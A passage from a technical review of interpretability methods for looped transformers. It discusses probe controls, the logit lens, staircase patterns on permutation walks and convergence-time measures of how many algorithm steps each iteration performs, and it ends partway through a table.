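One study trained probes to recover $X^{\top}y$ and $w_{\text{ols}}$ after every iteration of a looped transformer and after every layer of an untied one. In the untied transformer, the probes did best around the tenth layer and then got worse. In the looped transformer, their error kept falling with each iteration. The control probes were fitted on prompts in which every weight in $w$ was 1, so they could learn only input statistics, and were then tested on random weights. The real probes had lower error than the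 best control.

The looped transformer was clearly refining something related to the solution, but the evidence for gradient descent is weak. If gradient descent starts from $w = 0$, its first estimate is a multiple of $X^{\top}y$ and its last is close to $w_{\text{ols}}$, so the probes targeted only the two ends of the trace. Many iterative methods would produce the same improvement. The probes were also small neural networks that learned to combine information across input positions, so they may have done part of the computation themselves.

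### Staircases, flat bands and late bursts

On the permutation walk, the experimenter can probe for every hop at every layer and plot the results on a grid, with depth running from left to right and hops from bottom to top. If the network takes the hops one after another, each later hop first becomes readable at a later layer, so the readable cells form a staircase. With one hop per iteration, each stair is as wide as the block is deep. A staircase is good evidence that the hidden state encodes the trace in order, but not that the network uses the trace.

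A variable forms a flat band when probes can read it at every depth. The start node of a walk is an unsurprising example, since it is in the prompt. An intermediate value can also form a band if it correlates with the input. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) found that linear probes could read some intermediate quantities of an arithmetic task quite well even before the network was trained. A band therefore gives no evidence about whether or when the network computes a value.

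In a late burst, the probe decodes nothing for most of the depth and then decodes every step within a few layers. The network may perform all the steps in those layers. Or it may have done the work earlier, in a form the probe can't decode or at other input positions, and moved the results to the probed position at the end. Saparov and colleagues' path-finding transformer merged sets of nodes across many positions, and a probe at one position would have missed most of the merging.

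### The same walk in a looped and an untied transformer

Sesodia and colleagues used these grids to compare a four-layer block that runs for eight iterations with an untied 32-layer transformer. They trained both to predict every next token of the prompt and applied the loss only to the last layer's output, so neither was trained directly on the intermediate nodes. Training began with single hops and gradually added longer walks, up to 15 hops. They trained each design five times and counted a run as solving the task if it passed the 0.8 threshold at every walk length.

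| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 iterations | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.001, with extra loss on layers 8, 16 and 24 | | 2 of 5 |

At the highest learning rate, the gap between looped and untied transformers looks very large. None of the untied transformers, from 2 to 32 layers deep, solved the task. More training probably wouldn't have helped the 32-layer one, because its loss barely changed over the last 70,000 of its 100,000 updates. With the total fixed at 32 layer evaluations, looped blocks of two, four and eight layers each solved the task in at least four of five runs, but a 16-layer block looped twice never did.

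But most of the gap disappears at a learning rate of 0.0003, where untied transformers can learn the walk too. The looped transformers still learned it somewhat faster, in about 45,000 updates on average compared with 55,000, and they trained successfully at a wider range of learning rates. Besides sharing weights, the looped transformers had an iteration embedding and started training with their layers' output weights set to zero, unlike the untied ones. The embedding isn't essential, since three of four looped runs solved the task without it, but the different starting weights may have contributed to the advantage.

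The grids look very different even where both designs solve the task. The next table gives the first layer at which each node of a four-hop walk became decodable and the share of questions the network answered correctly. In the looped transformer, layer 4 ends the first iteration, layer 8 the second, and so on.

| Network | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, rate 0.0003, run A | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 100% |
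| Looped, rate 0.0003, run B | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 100% |
| Looped, rate 0.0003, run C | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 100% |
| Untied, rate 0.0003, run A | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 100% |
| Untied, rate 0.0003, run B | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 | 100% |
| Untied, rate 0.0003, run C | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 | 98% |
| Untied, extra loss, run A | 16 | 17 | 20 | 28 | 86% |
| Untied, extra loss, run B | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 | 100% |

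In the looped transformers, the nodes became decodable in order, usually a few layers apart, and the answer became decodable between the fourth and sixth iterations. The nodes also became decodable in order in five more looped runs at the higher learning rate, except that the third node never reached the threshold in the run that answered only 65% of first questions correctly. In all eight runs, the first hop became decodable only in the second iteration. The first iteration may organise the shuffled list of arrows, but probes that read only the position before the answer can't confirm this.

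In the untied transformers at the same learning rate, every node beyond the start became decodable between layers 25 and 32, with one exception at layer 17. In run C, the answer became decodable one layer before the third node, so the network probably didn't compute the answer from that node, at least in the form and at the position that the probe reads. At the higher learning rate, where the untied transformers failed, at most the first hop became decodable, at layer 27 or later.

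The result changed when Sesodia and colleagues applied the output layer to the states after layers 8, 16 and 24 of the untied transformer and added the error of those predictions to the training loss. Two of five runs then solved the task at the high learning rate, and both had a staircase with stairs of uneven width. The extra loss rewards early answers but doesn't require the network to predict intermediate nodes. The loss at layer 8 can fall much only if the network finishes short walks by then. This may push the hops into earlier layers, but Sesodia and colleagues leave the cause open.

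Untied transformers can therefore form a staircase too, but they need extra pressure during training to do so. Weight sharing seems to make a staircase the usual outcome of ordinary training on this task. The patterns were similar on eight-hop walks. The number of iterations available also changes how many hops each iteration covers.

For the extra-loss runs and the looped runs at the higher rate, the researchers used an older test split, in which questions about the same cycle could appear in both the training and test sets. They probed one looped run both ways, and the results agreed once they allowed for the older probes reading the state only at the end of each iteration.

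### Reading the state with the network's own output layer

A probe learns its own way to read the state, while the logit lens applies the network's own output layer to an intermediate state. The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by nostalgebraist, who applied it to the language model GPT-2 and saw rough early predictions gradually turn into the final one.

The post also explains that the lens works because transformer layers add their results to the existing state, so a direction in the state tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. A network could instead rotate its hidden state at every layer without losing any information, but then the output layer would produce nonsense when applied to any layer before the last. Nostalgebraist cautioned that the lens shows only some of what a state contains.

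For walks, Sesodia and colleagues stopped the loop after a given iteration and computed the probability that the network would write each node, including both digits of two-digit nodes. In one run of the looped transformer on eight-hop walks, the output after iteration $t$ was the node at hop $t$. The probability of that node rose from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7.

The lens and the probes give different results for nodes that the walk has already passed. The output layer never gave those nodes more than 0.10 of its probability, but trained probes could still read a passed node with at least half its peak selectivity for 2.2 more iterations on average, over three runs at the lower learning rate. So the hidden state at iteration 6 contains the current node and traces of the previous ones, while the output layer responds only to the current one. A probe could likewise detect node 3 at iteration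 5 after the network had moved on to a later node, so the first layer at which a node becomes decodable is more informative than the full range of layers where a probe finds it.

A more serious weakness is that the lens followed the walk in only one run for each number of iterations that Sesodia and colleagues tried. In the other runs, the output layer gave only the final answer, often not until the last iteration. Linear probes, however, read every hop of a four-hop walk in most runs. Training a looped transformer only on its last output does not require it to keep earlier states in a format that the output layer can read.

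This weakens the negative result of Lu and colleagues on small sums in Huginn-3.5B. Huginn loops a core of four layers and then runs two closing layers before its output layer. Lu and colleagues decoded the same states with the output layer alone and with the closing layers in front of it. For the state after the fourth core layer, the output layer alone gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while adding the closing layers gave almost only numbers. The reverse was true for the state after the first core layer. Lu and colleagues followed the sums at the layers where each method worked best, but they trained no probes. Sesodia and colleagues suggest the lack of trained probes as one reason their own findings differ. Another may be that Huginn's training varied the number of iterations and adjusted the weights using only the last eight.

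Training can also be designed to make states readable. Ouro-2.6B, another looped language model, runs 48 layers four times and is trained with a loss at the end of every iteration. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that the output layer's top prediction at the end of an iteration matched the network's final prediction up to 92% of the time. One layer before the end of the last iteration, agreement was 71%. A lens result therefore depends partly on where the loss was applied during training.

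Still, a lens can give a useful negative result when it finds the final answer too early. *Training a Transformer to Compose One Step Per Layer*, a 2026 forum post, describes two untied eight-layer transformers that combine symmetries of a triangle in sequences of up to six operations. In the first, the lens found the intermediate results appearing over successive layers, although one was barely above chance (26% against 17%). In the second, no intermediate result rose above chance, and the correct answer began to emerge by the third layer. Six operations that each depend on the previous result can't run one per layer in three layers, so the second transformer must have used another method.

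The two transformers differed because the first had initially learned from the final answer alone, while the second had to predict every token from the start. The author's looped transformers learned the sequential method more easily, but they too had to train on the answer alone first. Sesodia and colleagues' looped transformers formed staircases while predicting every token, so training on the answer first isn't necessary for all tasks.

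### Readability during training

Kohli and colleagues used the logit lens to track how a network changes as it trains on two-fact questions, each made of an entity followed by two relations. They applied the lens after every layer of a four-layer block that runs twice, looking for the intermediate or "bridge" entity at the position of the first relation and for the answer at the position of the second.

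Training went through three stages. In the first, the network answered the training questions but the bridge was not reliably readable, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. In the second, the bridge became readable in the earlier layers and the answer in deeper ones, and the network began to answer new questions built from facts it had already seen in other combinations. In the third, it also began to answer questions built from facts that training had never combined. A version with four iterations memorised the training set after about 100 passes through the training data and reached the third stage after about 10,000.

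So the bridge was readable long before the network could combine facts in general. A readable intermediate value accompanies a step-by-step method here, but doesn't guarantee that the method works on every input. The untied eight-layer transformer never completed the second lookup on facts that training had not combined. Its bridge became readable only from about the seventh layer, which left almost no layers for the lookup.

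## When does a probe report too much or too little?

A probe's score depends on the network, the probe itself, the examples used and the variable chosen. A probe can therefore score high on a network that never computes the variable, or low on one that always does. Most of these errors have a control that takes little work to run.

### A probe that does the computing

Hewitt and Liang also tried their control on a second task, in which the probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. (In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked".) A small neural network probe was right for 92.3% of words, and a simpler probe for 89.0%. The control task assigned every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary rule, such as "attach to the first word of the sentence". The neural network scored 93.0% on these rules, slightly more than on the real grammar, so its selectivity was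 −0.7 points. Its 92.3% is therefore very weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar.

On the part-of-speech task, shrinking the neural network probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 points to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to limit the complexity of such probes, did not consistently improve selectivity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that control tasks assume the network's states can't encode the random labels, so any success at predicting them must come from the probe. But if one layer preserves each word's identity more clearly than another, any probe can memorise random labels more easily from that layer's states. Hewitt and Liang suggest this as a reason why ELMo's first layer had lower selectivity than its second. Low selectivity therefore means that the probe's accuracy proves little, but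 it doesn't show that the layer lacks the variable.

### Values already in the input

A linear probe can add numbers, though it can't follow an arrow from one node to another. In the five-edge graph used earlier, the route S–A–C–D has length 4 + 1 + 3 = 8. If the hidden state merely stores copies of the edge lengths, a linear regression can add these three and output 8 even though the network added nothing.

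Linear probes can also approximate operations that they can't perform. Suppose a node has two routes whose lengths are independent and uniformly distributed over the same range, and the algorithm keeps the shorter one. The best linear prediction from the two lengths is half their sum minus a constant, which explains 75% of the variance in the minimum. A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.75 is therefore no evidence that the network compared the routes.

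The control for copied information is to fit the same probe to the raw input and count only the accuracy that the hidden state adds. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, calls the raw-input score the copy ceiling. He needed this control because every token he varied in a prompt, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence, left a trace in the state at the prompt's last token. In one experiment, the looped language model Ouro-1.4B answered word problems of the form $a + b - c$ without writing down $a + b$. Just before the last digit of the answer, a probe read the last digit of $a + b$ with an accuracy 21 points above the copy ceiling.

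Beating the ceiling shows only that the network combined the inputs somehow, because a generic mixture of $a$ and $b$ makes both their sum and their difference readable. Merin therefore gave each problem a twin that differed only in its first operation. On the problems that needed $a + b$, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variance in the state and the difference 0.4%. On the twins that needed $a - b$, the difference explained 0.8% and the sum 0.1%. The quantity each problem needed explained more variance, but the effect was tiny. The network may also have found the answer without computing $a + b$, and the probe may have recovered the sum by adding $c$ to the answer.

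An untrained network is a stricter control than the raw input, because its random layers already mix the inputs and can let a probe read out quantities that it could not read from the raw input. In the arithmetic task of *Represented Is Not Computed*, the raw input explained at most half of the variance in any intermediate value, so only the comparison with an untrained network gave reason to doubt the probe results.

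In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer untied transformer to continue transcripts of the board game Othello with legal moves, then probed it for the content of each square: black, white or empty. Their best linear probe was right for about 80% of squares, compared with 53% for always guessing "empty" and 71% to 73% for linear probes on an untrained copy of the network. The probe beat guessing by about 27 points, but training accounted for fewer than ten of them.

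### Examples on both sides of the split

Examples that share a prompt can end up in both the fitting set and the test set. In their older protocol, Sesodia and colleagues picked 80% of the questions at random for fitting, although each question has four siblings about the same cycle. All four siblings of a test question had only a $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, chance of also landing in the test set, so almost every test question had a sibling in the fitting set. About 19% of test questions had a sibling in the fitting set with the same start node, and therefore the same node at every hop.

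Shuffled labels can't reveal this problem because shuffling breaks the match between siblings. The control probe therefore stays near chance, while the real probe may benefit from the overlap. The newer split by prompt fixes this. The leak did no visible harm in the one looped run that Sesodia and colleagues probed with both splits, probably because a linear probe with about 4,000 weights has little capacity to memorise thousands of cycles.

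Other studies changed their conclusions after fixing how they split the data. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether the hidden states of Ouro-2.6B reveal which of two replies a person preferred. An earlier version turned each pair of replies into two rows of data, the difference between their states and its negative, and split the rows at random. A linear probe scored 84.5%. The score fell to 61.5% after Kirin kept each pair on one side of the split and fixed a smaller fault in how the inputs were truncated.

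The same mistake had made another probe look too weak. This probe labelled single replies as preferred or rejected and was right only 21.75% of the time, when chance is 50%. Most test replies had a partner in the fitting set from the same conversation with the opposite label, so the probe tended to match the reply to its conversation and give the partner's label. With a clean split, it was right 54.9% of the time. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found the same pattern in paired examples, with 24% under a random split and 56% under a clean one.

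How much a leak between training and test data inflates a score depends on the probe. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of hallucination in language models, a neural-network probe scored 0.904 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Its score fell to 0.765 when all questions about one person were kept on the same side of the split, while another method's score fell by only 0.009. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which used probes to detect errors in reasoning, scores from the two kinds of split agreed to within 0.003 for all five models. Kirin advises counting the pairs that cross the split, which should be zero.

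### Variables that coincide

Even with a clean split, a probe can succeed by reading a different variable that happens to have the same value. In the shortest-path example, the Bellman–Ford trace has four rounds and four distances per round, which makes 16 entries:

| After round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **4** | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | **5** | ∞ |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | **8** |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

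A probe for the "current estimate" that only decoded the final distances would be right on 10 of the 16 entries, because those entries already equal the final distance. If it also decoded how many edges separate each node from S, it could place the ∞ signs correctly and be right on 13 of 16. Only the three bold entries would show that it wasn't decoding the current estimate.

One control is to score the probe only on entries where the current estimate differs from the final distance, and to check its mistakes. If the probe reports 7, the final distance for D, instead of 8, the estimate after round 3, it is decoding the final answer. The experimenter can also generate graphs in which many early estimates are wrong by adding slow direct edges like the one from S to A.

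The permutation walk avoids most of this problem. On a single cycle of 16 nodes, the nodes on the way to the answer all differ from it. A probe for an earlier hop that had access only to the answer could rule out only that node and would have to guess among the other 15.

### A correct network with no readable trace

Failed probes are just as easy to misread. Sesodia and colleagues trained a looped transformer with a two-layer block and 16 iterations, and one run answered 99% of eight-hop questions correctly. The answer became decodable by iteration 10, but hops 2 to 7 never did. The same run answered 96% of four-hop questions correctly. Its probes' peak selectivity was 0.80 for the first hop, 0.33 for the second, 0.30 for the third and 0.84 for the answer. In another run of the same design, peak selectivity was at least 0.95 for all four.

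The logit lens did not show a clear sequence either. At iteration 13, the output layer gave about equal probability (0.28 each) to the second node, the third node and the answer, and it settled on the answer only after the last iteration.

The run may compute the middle nodes at other input positions, store them in a form that a linear probe can't read, or use another algorithm, such as doubling. It may also handle different walks differently. If, at some depth, the state contains the second node for half of the walks and nothing about it for the rest, a perfect probe would be right for $0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 0.53$ of all walks. Its selectivity would be about 0.47, and the node would count as not decodable. Such mixtures are plausible, since the pace of Wu and colleagues' network also varied from walk to walk. Scoring the probe separately for each group of inputs would reveal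 them.

A selectivity of 0.33 is also well above zero, so the run does encode something about its middle nodes.

### Present, but hard to read

Ordinary probes can miss values that are in the hidden state. Merin showed this for a digit copied from the question. He made ten copies of each word problem that differed only in that digit, so any difference between the copies' later states must come from it. He subtracted the average state of the ten copies from each copy's state, which removes everything they share, and fitted a probe to what was left. In Ouro-1.4B, this probe read the digit from the state at the last token of the prompt with 92% to 97% accuracy, on kinds of question that were not in its training data. An ordinary probe, which uses the state from one question at a time, reached 15% to 23%, where guessing gives 10%.

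More data closed only part of the gap. With 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe across the four language models Merin tested read the digit correctly 52% of the time. The digit changes the state only slightly, and differences between questions hide that change. On prompts that differ only in their numbers, such as bare additions, an ordinary probe read the digits almost perfectly. The prompts in a permutation walk all have the same form, so this problem is probably smaller there than in ordinary text. If a probe fails on word problems, that is weak evidence that the value is absent.

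### The wrong decoder

The search for intermediate results in Huginn-3.5B shows that findings can depend heavily on the decoder. Lu and colleagues gave Huginn 2,000 sums of three one-digit numbers to answer without written reasoning, and it got 19% right. They kept 67 correctly answered sums whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. Using only correct answers guards against blaming the decoder for the network's errors, but the remaining set is small.

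The best decoder differed from one core layer to another, and the differences were large. Averaged over 100 sums, the rank of the network's eventual answer among all tokens rose and fell by orders of magnitude within every iteration. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth core layer stands out because its output feeds both the next iteration and the closing layers. Someone who had tried only one decoder at one layer could have concluded that the state contains no numbers.

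At the layers where each decoder worked best, the ranks of the intermediate and the final result crossed around the sixth iteration for most sums. This may mean that Huginn re-evaluates its answer using the intermediate result, but Lu and colleagues leave that open. They decoded only the state at the last token, so they would have missed an intermediate result at an earlier position.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that a lens can also miss content when its map spans too many iterations. The lens estimates how a later state responds, on average, to small changes in an earlier one. It applies this linear map to the earlier state and decodes the result with the output layer. On Huginn, such maps worked across only about two iterations. On Ouro-2.6B, which runs four iterations, a map to the very last state produced only punctuation for the first three, while maps to the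 end of each iteration showed meaningful content from the second iteration on.

A decoder that works within one iteration can fail across two. One prompt asked about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The concept Italy, which the prompt never names, was present in both the second and third iterations, but a linear map from one to the other did not preserve it. The proposed explanation is that Ouro turns its state into something close to output tokens at the end of each iteration, because its training loss applies there, and then re-encodes it nonlinearly.

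### What the output layer cannot register

Many transformers rescale each hidden vector to a standard length before the output layer, so that multiplying the vector by a positive number changes nothing in the prediction. If $r$ is the rescaling, then $r(\alpha h) = r(h)$ for any $\alpha > 0$. The loss on that prediction therefore can't push the length up or down. But the length still matters to the loop, because a typical block adds its update to the unscaled state:

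$$F(h) = h + B(\mathrm{Norm}(h)).$$

In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) call this mismatch the readout blind spot. They trained looped language models with 44 and 129 million parameters, applying a prediction loss after each of the loop's four iterations. The final hidden vectors reached average lengths of 39,207 and 56,051. When they removed the rescaling before the output layer, so that the loss depended on length, the averages were 44 and 77. So even a loss at every iteration does not control everything the loop carries forward.

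The logit lens includes the same rescaling, so it cannot show a variable that a network stores in the length of its state, though a linear probe on the unscaled state could. Sharma and Vu did not find such a variable. When they reset every vector to its length after the first iteration, the prediction loss rose by at most 0.0055, so these models seem to have made little use of changes in length.

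Growing state length can also make a probe report too much. A probe fitted on states from all iterations together could infer the iteration number from length, and then appear to read any variable that changes steadily with that number. Fitting a separate probe for each iteration, as Sesodia and colleagues did, prevents this. Growth can also make the loop appear to do little, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. The models with rescaling predicted text about as well after one iteration as after four, while the models whose state length Sharma and Vu controlled improved with more iterations.

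### The wrong variable

In the Othello study, linear probes failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that small neural networks used as probes could read the board with error rates as low as 1.7%, and they concluded that the Othello network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network for whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. Linear probes for these labels were right for up to 99.6% of squares, against 75% for black and white.

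A disc's colour can be computed from two numbers. The first is +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear classifier on these numbers can get at most three of the four cases right, because no weighted sum of them behaves like their product. The neural-network probes could do the multiplication, so they succeeded. Their success correctly showed that the state contained the board, but it hid the simple form in which the state stored the board.

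A probe can also miss an algorithm's trace if the experimenter probes for the wrong form of it. Anyone who probed the tree-climbing network of Brinkmann and colleagues for the path down from the root would have missed its trace this way. Before concluding that a network has no trace, an experimenter should probe for the same information in other forms, such as the node counted from the end of the walk.

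### A checklist

The table lists controls for a probe that succeeds, then for a probe that fails. These controls test only what the state encodes, not what the network uses.

| Outcome | Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe succeeds | Fit the same probe to random labels that stay fixed for each token | The probe memorised the labels |
| | Fit it to the raw input | The probe built the value from copied inputs |
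| | Fit it to an untrained network | Random mixing made the value readable |
| | Keep each prompt or pair on one side of the split | The probe recognised related examples |
| | Score only cases where the variable differs from the final answer | The probe read the answer |
| | Compare twin problems that need different operations | Any mixture of the inputs would do |
| | Fit a separate probe for each iteration | The probe read the iteration number |
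| Probe fails | Compare prompts that differ in one token | Other differences between prompts drowned out the value |
| | Try other positions, layers and decoders | The value was somewhere else, or in another format |
| | Try a small nonlinear probe, with its own random-label control | The code was nonlinear |
| | Express the variable in other ways | The network tracks an equivalent variable |
| | Score groups of inputs separately | The network handles some inputs differently |

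## Which step has each iteration reached, and what does that predict?

A staircase pattern in a grid of probe scores, plotted by iteration and algorithm step, shows roughly when probes can first read each intermediate value. Specifying how many steps the network completes per iteration makes the claim that it runs an algorithm easier to refute, because that pace predicts what should happen when the loop stops early or runs longer.

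The number of steps a network has completed often differs from the number of iterations it has run. Wu and colleagues trained one network with eight iterations for an eight-hop walk and another with only six. The six-iteration network couldn't finish at one hop per iteration, and its decoded node moved at an irregular speed before settling on the answer. Even a network that makes exactly one step per iteration can start late. Liang and colleagues trained the same input-injection design on three tasks. After the third iteration, the output layer gave the result of the third step in the network for chains of relations, but the result of the second step in the other two networks. Someone who compared iteration 3 with step 3 in all three would wrongly conclude that two of them had failed.

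### Three iteration counts for the same walk

Sesodia and colleagues tested the one-hop-per-iteration rule directly. They used probes on looped transformers with fewer than, exactly, and more than eight iterations to find the first iteration at which each node in an eight-hop walk became decodable.

| Block | Iterations | Runs probed | Progress on eight-hop walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 16 | 3 | About one hop per iteration in two runs, finished by iteration 12 |
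| 4 layers | 8 | 3 | About one hop per iteration, finished by iteration 8 |
| 8 layers | 4 | 2 | Several hops per iteration, finished in iteration 4 |

The remaining 16-iteration run is the one whose middle nodes never became decodable. In the other two, nothing new appeared in the spare iterations after the walk ended. The logit lens gave similar results in the one run per design where it followed the walk. In the four-iteration network, the output layer favoured the fourth node after iteration 2 and the sixth after iteration 3, with probabilities of only 0.46 and 0.41. This corresponds to two hops per iteration.

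The number of iterations and the size of the block changed together, so that every network had 32 layer evaluations in total. The three designs are much more alike when their progress is measured in layers, since each took between 24 and 32 layers to make eight hops. The number of iterations may determine how many hops each iteration makes, but the same results would follow if a hop took three or four layers and a bigger block had room for more hops. Separating the two explanations requires changing the number of iterations while keeping the block the same.

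### Convergence time

Zhang and colleagues did this on their running-product tasks. The simplest example is parity, where the input 1, 0, 1, 1 has the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1. Because every position has its own correct answer, the experimenter can track which positions have been solved.

Their measure is the convergence time. Let $\hat{y}_i^{\,t}$ be the answer that the output layer gives at position $i$ after iteration $t$, let $T$ be the last iteration and let $n$ be the length of the input. Then

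$$\tau(n,i) = \min\{k : \hat{y}_i^{\,t} = \hat{y}_i^{\,T} \text{ for all } t \ge k\}, \qquad \tau_{\max}(n) = \max_i \tau(n,i).$$

The convergence time $\tau(n,i)$ is the first iteration after which the decoded answer at position $i$ no longer changes. If the answers at one position over six iterations are 4, 9, 7, 9, 9, 9, its convergence time is 4, even though 9 first appeared at iteration 2. Zhang and colleagues compute $\tau$ only for inputs that the network solves, because otherwise a position that settles early on a wrong answer would count as converging quickly.

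You can learn much more about the method from how convergence time grows with input length than from a single convergence time. The numbers below are for idealised networks that do one round of work per iteration.

| Method | $n=8$ | $n=16$ | $n=32$ | Growth of $\tau_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut with a fixed number of layers | 4 | 4 | 4 | Flat |
| Parallel scan, which doubles the stretch covered each time | 3 | 4 | 5 | Logarithmic |
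| Serial work, one position after another | 8 | 16 | 32 | Linear |

The shortcut and the parallel scan are almost indistinguishable at length 8, so Zhang and colleagues require at least three solved lengths before assigning a network to a class.

To calibrate the measure, they built a parity task in which each bit stays hidden until its own iteration, so no network can finish before the last bit arrives. Convergence time rose by 1.00 iterations per additional bit. The paper describes its shortcut controls as flat, but it reports slopes of 0.39 to 0.41 for parity networks trained with a fixed 12 iterations, over the few lengths those networks solved. A slope like that can't continue for long with only 12 iterations, but it shows that a modest slope over a narrow range of lengths is weak evidence for serial work.

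Convergence time also depends on the output layer. It is the iteration at which the answer became stable and readable, but the network may have finished computing the answer earlier. Zhang and colleagues therefore base their claims about mechanism on networks where they also overwrote hidden states and saw the damage follow the same moving boundary.

#### Answers that arrive and then fade

Using convergence time assumes that a network keeps its answers. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports networks that don't. The task gives the network the rule table of a small machine and a list of input symbols. Each symbol moves the machine into a new state and makes it emit an output, and the network must give both. The researchers trained a two-layer block on sequences of up to 32 symbols, with one iteration per symbol and a loss on the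 last position only.

The answer for symbol $k$ became correct at iteration $k$. But the early answers then faded, and by iteration 32 no test sequence had all 32 answers correct at once. Convergence time is therefore undefined for these networks, because it is defined only for inputs solved at every position. Zhou and colleagues instead record the first iteration at which at least 99% of the states and 99% of the outputs at a position are correct. An experimenter who records both times can distinguish how fast a network computes its answers from how well it retains them.

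### Training sets the pace

In every network that learned the running products of permutations of four objects, Zhang and colleagues found a steady pace, counted in positions per iteration. It was close to the training length divided by the training iterations:

$$p \approx \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{T_{\text{train}}}.$$

The next table gives the median pace for networks that have the same two-layer block and differ only in how many iterations they had in training.

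| Iterations in training | Pace that finishes just in time | Measured pace |
|---|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1 | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2 | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4 | 4.00 |

A power law fitted to 23 networks, whose required pace varied eightfold, has an exponent of 0.98 ± 0.04. An exponent of 1 would mean that pace is exactly proportional to $n_{\text{train}}/T_{\text{train}}$. In the first row, perhaps the most surprising, a network with two iterations per position used both, so each iteration did half a step.

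The rule does not always hold. On a harder group, the 60 even permutations of five objects, pace followed the rule up to about 2 but reached only about 2.5 when training required 4. On parity, pace never fell below 1 to 1.5, however many iterations were available. The suggested reason is that combining several bits is no harder than combining one, so the network gains nothing by going slower. When the number of training iterations grew only with the logarithm of the length, longer inputs required a faster pace. The networks settled at an intermediate pace of about 2, which was too slow to finish the longest training inputs.

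Retraining gives further evidence that the number of iterations causes the pace. When Zhang and colleagues continued training networks with a pace of 1 on the logarithmic schedule, the pace doubled. When they switched schedules in the opposite direction, it fell from 2.4 to 1.2. Similarly, Yang and colleagues had found earlier that their looped transformer for regression settled sooner when they trained it with fewer iterations. It is less clear why training would pick the slowest pace that finishes in time. Zhang and colleagues present this rule as a regularity, and they did not show that a faster solution was equally easy to learn in each case.

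The rule also fits the 16-iteration network of Sesodia and colleagues, which used about one iteration per hop on an eight-hop walk even though it had enough iterations to use two. Its training included walks of up to 15 hops, and in the direction test it walked forward even when the backward route was shorter. It therefore had to cover about 15/16 of a hop per iteration on its longest walks, and it seems to have kept much the same pace on shorter ones.

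### Why the skip test always passes

Two more obvious tests can be shown to fail once the hidden state has stopped changing. The first is to skip one iteration and see whether the answer changes, as it should if each iteration performs a necessary step. The second is to compare successive iterations, which should look similar if the network repeats one operation.

Let $G$ be the effect of one iteration on a given input. Suppose that after iteration $\tau^*$ the state has reached some $h^*$ with $G(h^*) = h^*$. Every later iteration then returns $h^*$, so skipping any number of them leaves the answer unchanged. These iterations also have identical attention patterns and identical responses to small changes, because both are functions of the state. All of this holds regardless of what happened before $\tau^*$, when the algorithm would have run. If the state still drifts by at most $\varepsilon$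 per iteration, skipping $k$ iterations moves the final state by at most $k\varepsilon$.

For a loop without an iteration embedding, the skip test has a further problem. Suppose we skip the iteration after iteration $j$ and run the rest. The final state is

$$G^{\,T-j-1}(h^{(j)}) = h^{(T-1)},$$

which doesn't depend on $j$. Skipping the second iteration and skipping the tenth have exactly the same effect, and both amount to stopping the loop one iteration early. The test can show only whether the answer was ready by then.

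Zhang and colleagues found that the skip test measures little in practice. They trained 64 looped transformers on parity and on adding one to a binary number. All were perfect on training lengths, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 1. Fifty of them solved enough medium-length inputs for a skip test, and all fifty kept every correct answer when an iteration was skipped. Measures of the similarity between successive iterations also predicted accuracy on longer inputs poorly, with rank correlations of at most 0.32 in absolute value.

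Measures taken while correct answers are still spreading along the input predicted accuracy on longer inputs much better. For three tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained 16 runs that differed only in their random seed. They measured how far along a 32-element input each run's correct answers had spread by the end of its usual number of iterations. The rank correlation between this distance and accuracy on longer inputs was 0.83 and 0.90 on the two permutation tasks and 0.58 on parity. For the similarity of successive states, the correlations were −0.02, −0.77 and 0.01. The −0.77 comes from a task where the runs split sharply into those that learned it and those that collapsed, which even a crude measure can tell apart.

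### Too few iterations and too many

If a network's pace is $p$ and the loop stops after $T$ iterations, roughly the first $pT$ of the $n$ positions should be correct and the rest should be guesses, so the share of correct answers should be about $pT/n$. Zhang and colleagues' networks for all 120 permutations of five objects suit this check because a random guess is almost never right. They trained on up to 32 elements with one iteration per element and had a pace of 1.00.

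| Iterations | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 elements, $pT/n$ | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | |
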